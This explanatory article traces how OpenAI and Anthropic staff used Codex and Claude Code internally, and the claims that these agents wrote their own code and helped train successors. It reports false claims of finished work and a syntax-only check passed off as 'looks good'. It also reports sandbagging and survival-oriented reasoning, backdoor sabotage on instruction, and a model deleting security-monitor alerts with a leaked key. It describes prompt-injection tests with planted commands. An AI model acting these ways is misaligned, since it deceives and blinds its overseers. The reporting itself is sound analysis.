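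OpenAI's main precaution was to ban the agent from accessing the internet. Ma said the safety tests had gone well, but the team preferred to start cautiously because OpenAI did not yet fully understand what an agent would do if left to act freely in its own environment. The ban meant the agent could not look up documentation or test anything that depended on a website. *The codex of ultimate vibing*, a commentary on LessWrong, complained about this but concluded that OpenAI seemed to have taken reasonable precautions.

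### What OpenAI's staff did with it

OpenAI wrote in the launch post that its technical teams "have started using Codex as part of their daily toolkit". It gave no number of users or start date. "Started" suggests the teams' use was recent, which fits the seven-week build.

Besides renaming, refactoring and writing tests, the post lists fixing bugs, drafting documentation, connecting components and laying the groundwork for new features. It also mentions planning at the start of the day and triaging on-call issues, which are faults sent to whichever engineer is on duty. The version that customers received could not see live systems or error logs. If staff had the same version, the agent could only have suggested fixes for on-call issues based on the code and whatever the engineer pasted in.

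OpenAI also named Cisco, Temporal, Superhuman and Kodiak as outside companies that had tried Codex before the release.

Embiricos told Sequoia Capital that many people in the pre-launch alpha did not find Codex especially useful. The team then looked at how OpenAI's own staff used similar tools and found that, unlike those testers, they started many tasks without polishing the request, sometimes ran the same one several times, and kept whatever turned out well. Swyx, one of the hosts of Latent Space and a trusted tester, had made the mistake of watching the agent write code, as he would with an ordinary AI editor. OpenAI changed how it introduced new users to the product as a result.

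This is the clearest case of staff use shaping Codex before its release. But OpenAI's staff, like Anthropic's, were unusual test users. Some had been using internal agents for months, so a product that suited them could still confuse experienced programmers outside the company.

Codex may also have been less effective in OpenAI's own code than the launch post implies. French-Owen thought it was "really good" at navigating a large codebase. But Embiricos described a colleague who built a new system quickly with tools like Codex, then produced new code far more slowly with the same tools when he or she had to move the system into ChatGPT's main codebase.

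Both can be right, since an agent may be good at finding the relevant files in an old, tangled codebase and still struggle to change them safely. French-Owen also says some of OpenAI's tests took around 30 minutes, even when run in parallel. An agent limited to an hour could not have run such tests many times, so staff probably got the best results on small tasks with quick checks. Those are also the tasks the launch post emphasises.

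In an interview after the launch, Wang said that the heaviest users inside OpenAI were producing ten or more pull requests a day. That figure is not evidence of what the typical engineer produced in April or May. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia asked whether every engineer and researcher at OpenAI now used Codex, Embiricos said "yeah" and went straight on to a story about something else, which is too casual a reply to count as a claim of universal use.

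### The published tests

Most of what OpenAI published about codex-1 before outsiders could try it concerned ability and safety. One of its tests used a benchmark that it describes as a curated set of real software tasks from inside OpenAI. In principle, this is better evidence about staff use than SWE-bench Verified, where codex-1 had only a small lead over o3. Embiricos pointed out that teams would reject many answers that pass SWE-bench because the style is wrong.

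OpenAI did not publish the benchmark's tasks or say how many there were, who chose them or how it graded the answers, so outsiders could not repeat the test. It also did not say whether the model had seen similar OpenAI code during training, which would make the test easier. The benchmark does show that OpenAI tested the model on the company's own engineering work before the release. Anthropic did not report a similar test for Claude Code.

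The system card addendum, published on launch day, covers four product risks: a user might ask for something harmful, a hidden instruction might hijack the agent, the agent might make a mistake, or it might report finishing work that it had not done. According to the LessWrong commentary, OpenAI could easily have decided it didn't owe anyone a system card for Codex.

OpenAI trained codex-1 to refuse to write malicious software. The model refused 97 percent of requests in a large synthetic test set and 98 percent in a smaller one written by the company's policy experts. OpenAI said it was concerned about blocking legitimate work that resembles malware, such as low-level operating system programming, but it did not report how often codex-1 wrongly refused such work, which would have mattered more to engineers.

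On general refusal tests covering subjects such as hate speech and personal data, codex-1 scored slightly below o3 in six of thirteen categories and matched it in the rest. Its lowest score was 0.96 out of 1. It did about as well as o3 on StrongReject, a test of prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules.

OpenAI tested whether codex-1 would follow hidden instructions by planting commands in the coding environment, such as telling it to stop its task or to end its answer with "HACKED!". Codex-1 ignored them in 98 percent of cases. These example attacks were crude, and a determined attacker would try something subtler. The lack of internet access was the stronger defence, because even a hijacked agent could not send code out of the container. It could still make a harmful change to the code, which only a reviewer would catch.

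The finding that matters most for staff use is that, in early testing, Codex often reported finishing impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. OpenAI then trained it in deliberately broken environments, with key files missing or the wrong repository loaded, and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't finish. On artificial test cases, the share in which it correctly reported this rose from 15 to 85 percent.

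That is a large improvement, but the model still failed to admit the problem in roughly one such case in seven. Anyone who used an early version, before this training, therefore had a tool that was unreliable at reporting its own failures. Embiricos and Wang do not mention the problem in their interviews, though Wang did say that on very long tasks the model sometimes came back after 30 minutes and apologised that it didn't have enough time. Users found this frustrating, but the training had rewarded the model for admitting failure in this way.

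Alessio, the other host of Latent Space, ran into a milder version of the problem on launch day. Codex could not figure out how to run the tests in his Ruby project, so it checked only that the file's syntax was valid and, as he put it, told him the change looked good. He thought an AGENTS.md file might have prevented this. Without one, a reviewer would have had to notice that Codex had checked only the syntax.

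The addendum ends by addressing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that codex-1 did not reach the "High" level in any of the three categories tracked under the company's Preparedness Framework. The addendum reports no new tests of these capabilities. OpenAI instead relied on the results for o3, arguing that the extra training had not changed the model much because its SWE-bench scores were similar. This is reasonable for a model so close to o3, though SWE-bench is weak evidence about the other categories, which have nothing to do with fixing software.

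### Access and limits inside the company

Claude Code was one engineer's side project, and Anthropic's staff as a whole had it for about three months before customers did. The Codex cloud agent was a planned product, which OpenAI's staff could have used for a few weeks at most before its release. The contrast is weaker if we include OpenAI's earlier prototypes, which also began with a few people working without permission and may have been in use for as long as Claude Code was. The companies also took different risks with their staff. Claude Code ran on employees' own computers throughout, while OpenAI moved its agent into containers before most people had heard of it. French-Owen describes that move as a bet that users would treat the agent like a co-worker who goes away and returns with a pull request. Embiricos also cites safety.

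It is still unclear who at OpenAI could use Codex and on which code, since OpenAI has not published a list of teams or said whether researchers could use it on the code that trains its models. Engineers on the Codex team clearly used it on their own product. They chose the code name WHAM because the word hardly appeared elsewhere in the code, so an agent searching for it would go straight to the right files. Embiricos, a product manager, also used Codex to answer questions he would otherwise have put to engineers.

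French-Owen says OpenAI keeps its code in one giant repository, where software written by Google veterans sits beside throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. One of the Latent Space hosts mentioned seeing a demo of Codex on what the transcript calls the company's "model repo", probably a mishearing of "monorepo", the usual term for such a repository. Neither Embiricos nor Ma corrected him. If he was right, staff could use Codex on a codebase that included research work as well as ChatGPT. It is unknown how much of that code went into any one container, or whether OpenAI kept sensitive parts out.

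The safeguards in the addendum apply to the product that customers got. OpenAI describes two new automatic monitors, one for requests to write malware and one for other forbidden tasks, but does not say whether they also covered employees. It also does not say whether the staff version had the same ban on internet access, or whether a second person had to review code that an employee's agent had written. In the Sequoia interview, Embiricos said developers normally check the agent's work before passing it to the team for review, but he was describing how the product fitted into ordinary engineering and did not say that OpenAI enforced this on its own staff.

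## Claude Code writing its own code, and Cowork

By the time OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, Claude Code was writing most of its own code. On Latent Space, Cherny estimated the share at 80 to 90 percent, which the show notes rounded to 80. He said the team usually let Claude write the code first, and a person took over if the result was poor. He kept some jobs for himself, such as intricate changes to how the program organises its data, because he had strong opinions about them and found it easier to do the work than to explain it. Neither he nor Wu, who both worked on the product every day, mentioned a count, so the figure is an informed guess.

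### From 80 to 100 percent

The 80 percent figure is for a product, not for Cherny's own code, but people often confuse the two because he is the main source for both. According to AI Productivity's *Claude Code's Lead Engineer Now Ships 10-30 PRs Daily, Writes Zero Code*, a short item on a site about AI tools, Claude Code wrote about 20 percent of his code in February 2025, 30 percent in May and all of it by November. Elsewhere, he has recalled the share at launch as 10 percent.

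The two figures for May are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 30 percent of Cherny's code and 80 percent of the product's, he can have contributed at most about 29 percent of the codebase, and only if Claude wrote all of his colleagues' code. If it wrote 90 percent of theirs, his share drops to about 17 percent. That is low for the engineer who created the program and led the team, so at least one of the figures is probably imprecise.

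The figures for late 2025 are firmer because Cherny gave counts. In a post that Willison reproduced on 27 December, he reported 259 pull requests in thirty days, or between eight and nine a day, and said that Claude Code running Opus 4.5 had written every line. The pull requests added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so most of the work replaced existing code. A month later he wrote on X that Claude Code had written all of his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand (Fortune, 2026).

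In spring 2026 Cherny made the same claim for the product, telling Platformer that Claude Code had written 100 percent of its own code for over six months. That would date the change to about November 2025. But in late January a spokesperson had given Fortune a figure for Claude Code that Index.vn relayed as around 90 percent. Both could be right if the spokesperson meant all the code in the product, including older lines that people had typed, and Cherny meant only new code. He may also have extended his own experience to the whole team. Anthropic has not published the data that would settle it. For January, the spokesperson's figure is safer because it is lower and does not come from the head of the product.

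Even if the 100 percent figure is accurate, it covers only who typed the code. Cherny told Platformer that typing used to take up perhaps half his day, and that he spent the rest debugging, planning and talking to users. He also objected to how people quote his remark that coding is "solved". He meant the kind of coding he does, on small and fairly new codebases such as Claude Code's, and he said the model still made mistakes in some customers' large, complicated codebases.

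### The product loop

When people say that Claude Code builds itself, they mean that it does more and more of the steps in the ordinary maintenance of its own software. An employee asks for a fix or a feature. Claude Code then edits part of its own harness, such as the terminal interface, a tool, a permission check or the standing instructions sent to the model with every task. It runs the tests, corrects what fails and opens a pull request.

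Claude also does some of the checking. In May 2025 the team had an automated job in Claude Code's repository that ran Claude Code on proposed changes. It looked for spelling mistakes, comments that no longer matched the code and calls to the wrong networking library, then committed its corrections to the same pull request. Cherny said rules like these were hard to write for a conventional checking tool, while Claude needed only a line of plain English for each.

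After review, the change goes into a new build, which staff run before customers do. Zieminski, a newsletter writer citing Anthropic's internal research, says the company makes 60 to 100 internal releases of Claude Code a day. Staff complaints in the feedback channel then become the next requests.

Each new build in this cycle changes the tools and instructions around the model but not the model's weights, so the model's ability limits what the cycle can achieve. Much of the team's recent work on the harness has been removing things. Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the team cut Claude Code's standing instructions by 80 percent for its newest models. Examples that had helped older models were holding the new ones back.

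By 2026 the agent was also starting some of the work itself. Cherny told a Fortune conference in June that on many mornings he found pull requests that Claude had come up with on its own, with screenshots to show that the changes worked. Lichtenberg, who reported the talk, writes that the ideas came from GitHub issues, Twitter and Slack.

Claude Tag, a version of the agent that works inside Slack, does something similar for whole teams. A team can tell it once to watch a channel for bug reports and propose a fix for each. Wu said in July that Anthropic's internal version landed 65 percent of the product engineering team's pull requests. A one-line fix counts as much as a new feature in that figure. She also said Claude Code was still better for the most complex tasks.

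At the conference, Cherny said Claude Code could be "the first product that actually just takes off". When the interviewer asked whether the pace worried him, he said yes. The evidence for a take-off is thin so far. The cycle has become faster and needs less typing, but people still decide which features to keep, and nobody has shown that each version of the harness leads to a larger improvement in the next.

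### The training loop

Anthropic's researchers also use Claude Code while they train the next Claude model, which then runs in Claude Code. This loop does change the weights, because each cycle produces a new model, but a cycle takes months.

The most detailed account is *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, an undated booklet that Anthropic compiled from interviews with its heaviest users. It must date from around the end of the research preview or later, since the product designers describe deleting the words "research preview" from the code. Anthropic wrote it to win customers and chose enthusiasts to interview, so its admissions are more informative than its praise.

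One of the teams works on reinforcement learning, particularly on moving model weights around Anthropic's computing cluster. Its engineers let Claude Code write most of the code for small and medium features, such as an authentication mechanism for the components that transfer weights, while they watched and steered. They reported that Claude Code succeeded on the first attempt only about a third of the time, that its debugging was inconsistent, and that it sometimes organised code in questionable ways. They saved their work often so they could discard failed attempts.

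The code was sensitive, although this work is a long way from an agent training its successor. A mistake in an authentication mechanism can weaken the protection of the model weights, and maintaining core infrastructure is one of the privileged tasks that Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose. The engineers' close supervision was therefore an important safeguard, and the success rate of one in three was a good reason to continue it.

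Data scientists at Anthropic supervised Claude Code less. They knew very little JavaScript or TypeScript, and had it write whole applications for examining training data and the performance of models in training, including one of 5,000 lines. According to the booklet, they did not need to understand the code, and such applications were quick to prototype because they require little knowledge of the rest of the codebase. But a dashboard that plots the wrong numbers can mislead people about how training is going, and someone who cannot read the code is less likely to notice the error.

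Researchers also learn how a new model behaves from staff use. A team that builds API features said that its Claude Code automatically ran the latest research snapshots of Claude, and that this had become its main way of experiencing changes in the model. Staff could therefore use a public tool with a model that customers did not have.

Anthropic has also used its products more directly in training. Felix Rieseberg, an engineer on Cowork, described its evaluations in Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*. His team takes the full transcript of a task, including all the tools the model had, and measures how the output changes when they change something in the setup. He said Anthropic also used these evaluations in training and trained on Cowork "a little bit". He did not explain whose tasks the transcripts came from. His remark supports Cherny's claim that a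 coding product would help Anthropic build better coding models. Until then, the evidence for that claim was mainly Cherny's own word.

Anthropic has said little about the size of the effect. Wu made the strong claim that Claude Code is the company's "one lever" for making its researchers productive, but gave no number. Amodei gave a more useful estimate, a modest speed-up of 15 to 20 percent.

### Cowork

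On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for people who do not program. A user gives it a folder, and it can rename and sort the files, turn screenshots of receipts into a spreadsheet or draft a report from notes. Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Cowork* (2026), that developers had started using Claude Code for almost everything besides coding, and that Cowork had "the very same foundations" as Claude Code. The post did not mention how Anthropic had written Cowork.

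The claim that Claude Code wrote Cowork comes from Anthropic employees. Business News Orange County (2026) reported that Cherny wrote on X that Claude Code had written "pretty much all" of Cowork, while Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026) quotes him as saying "all". The Axios headline is wrong about which program did the writing, since Claude Code wrote Cowork. Nolan (2026) uses "largely" in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, paraphrasing an interview with him.

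Rieseberg said the team met in person to decide on the architecture and the product, and that each developer managed three to eight Claude instances that built features, fixed bugs or researched possible solutions. He told Axios that the team had spent more time on these decisions than on writing individual lines of code. People may therefore have written some lines by hand, so "pretty much all" is probably the most accurate version of the claim. The claim is plausible given what Cherny was reporting about his own work in the same weeks, but every version of it comes from the team that made the product.

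Rieseberg gave the other well-known figure on launch day, when he said the work took a week and a half. VentureBeat traces the story to a livestream hosted by Dan Shipper, who runs the newsletter Every. Rieseberg has since asked people to qualify the number. He told Latent Space that Anthropic had been making similar prototypes for at least a year and a half, and that Cowork combined their best pieces. One colleague had built something that looked a lot like Cowork, but that work led instead to skills, text files that teach Claude a procedure.

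The team also started from Claude Code and added to it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* concludes that Rieseberg's figure of a week and a half probably referred mainly to the front end. The figure is therefore the time a small team and its agents needed to assemble existing parts into a product, which is still fast, and not the time Claude Code would need to write one from scratch.

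The short build left staff little time to test the finished product. Rieseberg says that within the first week of development he was using Cowork on Anthropic's internal crash reports. He had it read the list, pick out the bugs that looked fixable, write a prompt for each, and start a separate Claude Code task in the cloud for every prompt. He did not say how many other employees had Cowork before 12 January.

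The public version of Cowork could read and edit only the folders and services that the user opened to it, and Anthropic said it would ask before taking any significant action. It ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own, with controls on network traffic in and out. Inside the virtual machine, the agent could install what it needed without asking. Rieseberg considered the virtual machine safer than asking users to approve every command, because a lawyer or a marketer cannot judge whether an agent should install a particular piece of software.

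Anthropic warned users that Cowork could still delete their files if it misread an instruction, and that text planted on a web page could hijack it. By 24 January, according to Nolan, the company had added deletion protection after a user accidentally lost files. The team knew about the danger before the launch but added the safeguard afterwards, which suggests that building Cowork so quickly left users less protected at launch.

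Anthropic first released Cowork as a research preview for Mac users on the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month according to *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026). It extended access to subscribers on the $20 plan four days later, to business customers on 23 January and to Windows users on 10 February.

### What staff get before customers

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code for free and get new features before their public release. Wu told Willison that the team first shares a new feature with everyone at Anthropic and some early customers, then releases it only if it reaches a set number of active users and keeps enough of them. Wu did not give the thresholds.

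This filter is sensible because a developer's enthusiasm for a new feature is poor evidence that anyone else needs it. But it also means that Anthropic's staff decide much of what customers see based on their own preferences. Wu did not understand the appeal of remote control, which lets a user steer a laptop session from a phone, until many people told her they used it from the couch every night.

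Anthropic's staff had auto mode from January 2026, and the public got it on 24 March. In this setting, a classifier built on a Claude Sonnet model blocks risky actions. It also enforces limits that the user sets in the conversation, so if the user has written "don't push", it stops the agent from sending code to GitHub. Before the public release, employees were running agents on Anthropic's own systems while the company was still strengthening this safeguard.

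By July almost everyone at the company used the mode, according to Wu. She said the team had fixed every problem that outside testers found, but that the classifier did not catch everything. Anthropic had yet to publish the evaluations behind her confidence. Staff were not necessarily taking more risk than customers in those months, since customers could already turn off the permission prompts altogether, as Willison mostly did.

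Staff may also get changes to the software underlying Claude Code early. Claude Code runs on Bun, which its developer, Jarred Sumner, rewrote in another programming language with Claude's help. Cherny said this took six days, compared with an estimate of about a year for a human team. Shihipar told Willison that the Claude Code team was using the new version internally. Willison checked and found that customers had apparently had it since 17 June, so even team members can lose track of how far ahead of the public they are.

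The gap between internal use and public release was clearer for Claude Tag. Wu gave her figure of 65 percent of pull requests about a week after the public launch, and a team does not move most of its work to a new tool in a week. Her phrase "our internal version" also implies that staff used a slightly different product from customers.

### Which changes people still review

In May 2025, according to Wu, people still reviewed a lot of the code. According to the booklet on Anthropic's teams, the Claude Code developers let the agent run without interruption on prototypes and features at the edge of the product, and took over when the result was about 80 percent complete. When the team had Claude add keyboard controls in the style of the text editor Vim, roughly 70 percent of the final code came from its unsupervised work. For the core of the product, the developers gave Claude detailed instructions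 and watched as it wrote.

Code review changed more slowly than code writing. Wu told Willison that people at first reviewed every change, and the team then spent more than six months handing parts of the job to an automated reviewer that also runs on Claude. If the reviewer was catching every problem in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring a person to check those files. When a faulty change caused an incident, the team added it to a set of tests that later versions of the reviewer had to pass. By her dates, the team began handing over review around the turn of the year, shortly after Claude had taken over nearly all the writing.

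In July 2026, the most critical changes to the core still needed manual review and approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that area. Shihipar gave the example of the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model. The automated reviewer did the entire review for changes to what Wu called the outer layers. She said the team was trying to reach a point where people did not need to be involved.

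Cherny had given a slightly different account a month earlier. He told the Fortune conference that a group of Claude instances with different roles reviewed pull requests and caught "pretty much every bug", and Lichtenberg reports that a human still approved each pull request. A human may have approved changes that only Claude had read, or Cherny may have been thinking of the core. Wu's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and less flattering to the company.

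A weakness of this arrangement is that Claude may be bad at spotting the kinds of mistake it makes. Testing the reviewer on past incidents helps with errors the team has already seen, but it reveals little about new ones. The errors that matter most in a harness, such as a gap in a permission check, may not cause a visible incident for a long time. Keeping human reviewers on the critical code is a reasonable answer, provided the team has correctly identified which code is critical. Neither Wu nor Shihipar said how much of Claude Code the team now treats as non-critical, or how many incidents the automated reviewer has let through.

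## GPT-5.3-Codex and the claim that it helped create itself

In its launch post of 5 February 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, OpenAI wrote that "GPT‑5.3‑Codex is our first model that was instrumental in creating itself." This was a bolder claim than Anthropic's staff were making at the time, when they described an agent that wrote its own harness. An agent can edit a harness like any other program, but nobody can rewrite a model line by line, so it is less obvious what helping to create one would involve. By the time of the launch, OpenAI's staff had spent almost nine months giving Codex larger and larger jobs.

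### From unit tests to a whole app

OpenAI wrote its undated guide to how its own teams used Codex while Codex was still in research preview. The guide probably dates from after 3 June 2025, because it recommends the internet access that customers got that day. The jobs it describes are small. An engineer on call pasted in an error trace and asked where the login code was. Another pointed Codex at poorly tested modules overnight and found pull requests with unit tests in the morning. A third merged four pull requests on a day full of meetings. OpenAI advised giving Codex tasks that would take a person about an hour, or a few hundred lines of code.

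None of the guide's 15 quotations comes from a researcher. The person closest to the models was an engineer who worked on serving them to users and said five minutes spent on a prompt saved 30 minutes of looking for performance problems. The guide is decent evidence that Codex had spread through OpenAI's engineering teams in 2025, but it doesn't show that anyone was using it to train models.

OpenAI staff also told Ars Technica that they used Codex to improve Codex. That could mean editing the software around the model or helping to train the next model, and staff came to use Codex for both. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the team estimates Codex wrote more than 90 percent of the Codex app's code, and describes the team training the next Codex model with the current one.

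*How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025) is the fullest account of a single project. Sora was OpenAI's video generator, which the company has since withdrawn. Four engineers built the Android app between 8 October and 5 November 2025. OpenAI's employees had an internal build after 18 days, and the public got the app ten days later. Hum and Marsan, who both work at OpenAI, estimate that Codex wrote 85 percent of the app, but do not explain how they got that figure.

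The engineers designed the architecture, implemented the login and basic networking code, and wrote a few complete features for Codex to imitate. They had also tried telling Codex to build the whole app from the iPhone version, but soon gave up because the result technically worked but was not good to use. Codex could not open the app on a phone, so only a person could notice that scrolling felt wrong. The iPhone app still helped a great deal, because Codex could read its code and write the Android equivalent. The engineers therefore spent the 28 days bringing an existing product to a second platform, which is much easier than inventing one.

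The project used about 5 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. That is roughly 45 million per engineer per day, but much of it was probably the task history that Codex resends with every query.

Staff were probably also slightly ahead of the public in this project. The engineers used an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex. Hum and Marsan raise the question of whether they had a secret model, and answer that any developer could use the same version "today", meaning in December. They do not say whether developers could already use it in October, and the words "early version" suggest that they could not. If so, OpenAI was building a commercial product on a model that its customers did not yet have.

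Towards the end, the engineers were often running several Codex sessions at once and spent more time reviewing code than writing it. A month after the app's launch, OpenAI was publicly stressing that people should remain responsible for the result. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025), a summary of a company event, describes the approach as moving faster with agents while keeping humans "fully accountable for every line that ships".

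The Codex team soon stretched that principle by automating parts of its own work. Every's *How OpenAI's Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, from February 2026, reports that Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, ran an automated job several times a day that picked a random file and looked for bugs. His colleague Andrew Ambrosino had one that resolved conflicts between people's changes every hour or two. Another job, popular with the team, checked the past day's pull requests for signs of breakage and pushed a fix before anyone noticed the bug. People can be accountable for code they have not read, but accountability then offers less protection. Sottiaux and Ambrosino regarded review as the next bottleneck, because someone still had to click through the app to check that it worked.

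### The tasks behind the claim

OpenAI explained its claim by saying that the Codex team had used early versions of the new model to "debug its own training, manage its own deployment, and diagnose test results and evaluations". Later in the post it gave examples:

| Task | What the agent did | What people did | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Monitored and debugged the run, tracked patterns over its course, proposed fixes | The research team used the agent. OpenAI does not say who judged the fixes | A description only |
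| Comparison with earlier models | Analysed the quality of interactions and built applications that displayed differences in behaviour | Researchers used the applications to study the model | A description only |
| Harness | Found errors in how the harness presented text to the model, and the cause of low cache hit rates | Engineers set it to work when users met strange problems | The types of bug, with no count |
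| Launch | Adjusted the number of GPUs to surges in traffic and kept response times stable | The team ran the launch with its help | A description only |
| Productivity in alpha testing | Wrote simple classifiers, ran them over all session logs and reported its conclusions | One researcher asked the question | The conclusion, with no figures |
| Data from alpha testing | Built data pipelines and charts, and summarised thousands of data points | A data scientist worked with it and analysed the results | The summary took under three minutes |

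OpenAI's post does not always make clear which model did the work. It names GPT-5.3-Codex as the model that adjusted the GPUs, wrote the classifiers and built the pipelines. For the training run and the harness, it says only "Codex", the name of the product, which staff could also run on older models. The remark about early versions implies that the new model did at least some of the debugging. The work on the training run is the best support for the word "creating", but the post is least clear about which model did that work.

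Some of the other tasks have little to do with creating a model. A cache hit rate measures how often the servers can reuse work from an earlier query. Raising a low rate makes Codex faster and cheaper to run, but this improves the harness and the servers. Adjusting GPU capacity to traffic during the launch helps run a model that already exists.

In the productivity study, which OpenAI describes in the most detail, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex got done per turn. The model wrote regex classifiers, which search text for set patterns, to estimate how often it had asked for clarification, how often users had responded positively or negatively, and how much progress it had made. It concluded that users were happier, that it asked fewer clarifying questions, and that it made more progress per turn.

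So the model devised the measure, applied it and wrote the favorable report on its own performance. Nothing suggests that it skewed the result, and a person can easily check patterns this simple. But OpenAI did not say whether anyone checked them by reading the logs, or which sessions were used for comparison. Testers may also be more likely to praise a model they know is new.

According to the post, many researchers and engineers at OpenAI said their jobs were fundamentally different from two months earlier, and the company found a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams. OpenAI published no estimate of the time saved and no example of a fault in the training run that the agent had caught. The post therefore shows that staff used Codex around the training of GPT-5.3-Codex, but not how much difference it made.

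### Debugging a run and designing a successor

The phrase "creating itself" makes sense if early versions of a model help produce later ones. Training changes a model gradually, and developers can save a version before the run is over. Staff can load that version into Codex and have it work on the training that will produce the next one. OpenAI described roughly this when it wrote that early versions had allowed the team "to improve training and support the deployment of later versions". Those early versions shared much of their training with the finished model, but they were not the same model.

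Most of this help was engineering. A training run can fail from routine problems such as a crashed job or a fault in the data pipeline, and someone has to read the logs, find the cause and restart the work. An agent that does this well saves researchers time without deciding anything about the model. Designing a successor would mean choosing its size, its training data, the tasks it practises on and the behaviour that earns a reward, and judging whether the result is better. The launch post does not indicate that Codex made any of those choices.

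The "proposed fixes" are the hardest to classify. Fixing a crashed job is maintenance, but fixing a bad habit in the model, such as asking too many questions, could mean changing its training, and an agent that proposed such changes would be taking part in research. OpenAI did not say which sort of fix Codex proposed, or how many the researchers adopted. It did say that the recent improvements built on research projects "spanning months or years across all of OpenAI", which gives people most of the credit.

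It is also unclear in what sense GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to be instrumental in creating itself. Codex had fixed a bug in its own product the night before its launch in May 2025, and The Pragmatic Engineer reports that OpenAI routinely uses each Codex model to help train the next. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been the first to help with its own training run and not only its successor's, or it may have been the first that staff found useful enough to call instrumental.

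### Two tests of research ability

The same day, OpenAI published the model's safety document, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The card states that GPT-5.3-Codex does not reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defines that level as equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer, and ruled it out based on two tests.

One of them, Monorepo-Bench, tests whether the model can reproduce changes that resemble real pull requests in a large internal repository. The model receives the code from before the change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests check the result. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model.

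The other, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, is closer to the launch claim because it tests the skill needed to debug a training run. It has 20 real problems, each of which delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day, such as an unexplained drop in performance or strange figures from a training run. The model gets the code and the records of the run, and has to find the cause. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower than its predecessor.

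The difference may be chance, since each of the 20 problems is worth five percentage points. But the result makes it unlikely that the new model was much better at diagnosing hard research problems than the one staff already had. The launch post also shows little gain on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software tasks, where the score rose from 56.4 to 56.8 percent. The score rose much more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working in a terminal, from 64.0 to 77.3 percent.

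The launch claim and the card are therefore compatible if "instrumental" means that the model did much useful work in terminals and logs while researchers directed it. They conflict only if the launch post means that the model had become a better researcher. The 20 problems are also harder than most of what goes wrong in a training run, because each had held up a team for more than a day. A model can fail on those and still fix many smaller faults. OpenAI had also placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High for self-improvement, so the formal rating had not changed.

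### Ordinary tool use or a feedback loop

Landymore, in the Futurism article *OpenAI's Latest AI Was Created Using "Itself," Company Claims*, is sceptical of the claim. He points out that OpenAI restated it more mildly, as Codex accelerating its own development, and concludes that the model helped human coders with some of their tasks. He thinks this may be impressive but is far from models building new models on their own. He discusses the claim alongside Cherny's statement about AI-written code at Anthropic, and complains that it is still unclear what such figures mean in practice.

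The list of tasks mostly supports him. A good coding agent could do every item for any company with large computer systems and a lot of data. But his summary leaves out the analysis of the model's behaviour, which is closer to research than to coding.

Other readers took the news as the start of something larger. Landymore quotes an AI newsletter writer who wrote "Holy moly — so it begins!" Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, raised a more careful version of the worry based on the system card. He warned that OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is "very high". An AI that could fully replace a mid-career research engineer would already be transforming research, so a model rated below High could give its developers no help at all or speed them up considerably.

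This matters because of the feedback loop between internal tools and better models that Stix and colleagues had described ten months earlier. Even ordinary tool use can contribute to that loop if the tool is used to train models. The strength of the loop depends on how much of the work the agent can take over. If debugging took a fifth of a project's time and Codex halved that, the project would finish only a tenth sooner. OpenAI has published neither figure for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the launch post is evidence of some feedback but not enough to estimate how much.

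Apollo Research tested a near-final version by instructing it to sabotage another model during training, for instance by inserting a hidden backdoor. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human machine-learning practitioners. Apollo also found that the model occasionally underperformed on purpose in tests of its knowledge, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival". Such covert behaviour remained rare, at about the same rate as in earlier models.

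The model that staff were using to debug training runs was also good at corrupting them when told to. In the card, OpenAI replied that the tests were short and sandboxed, that the model had been explicitly instructed to do harm, and that the results did not show whether it could hide sabotage from people monitoring it. OpenAI had no evidence that the model was inclined to try. That is a fair answer for February 2026, but Apollo's point was that developers can now rely less on their models being incapable of sabotage.

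### The High rating for cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Under the framework, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was the first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). However, according to the card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests.

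The biggest change was on the Cyber Range, where a model must carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in the company's hardest set, which tests the planning of multi-stage attacks.

In one scenario the model set off so many alerts that the test blocked it from finishing. It then found a key that the designers had left in a log by mistake, used it to get into the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed this, the model kept trying similar workarounds without success.

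The rating is compatible with the launch claim, because attacking a network and designing a better model are different abilities. The cyber results make part of the claim more believable, because staff also needed Codex to get through long series of commands, recover from errors and find useful details in logs. The same skills are a reason to watch closely what such an agent does inside the company that made it.

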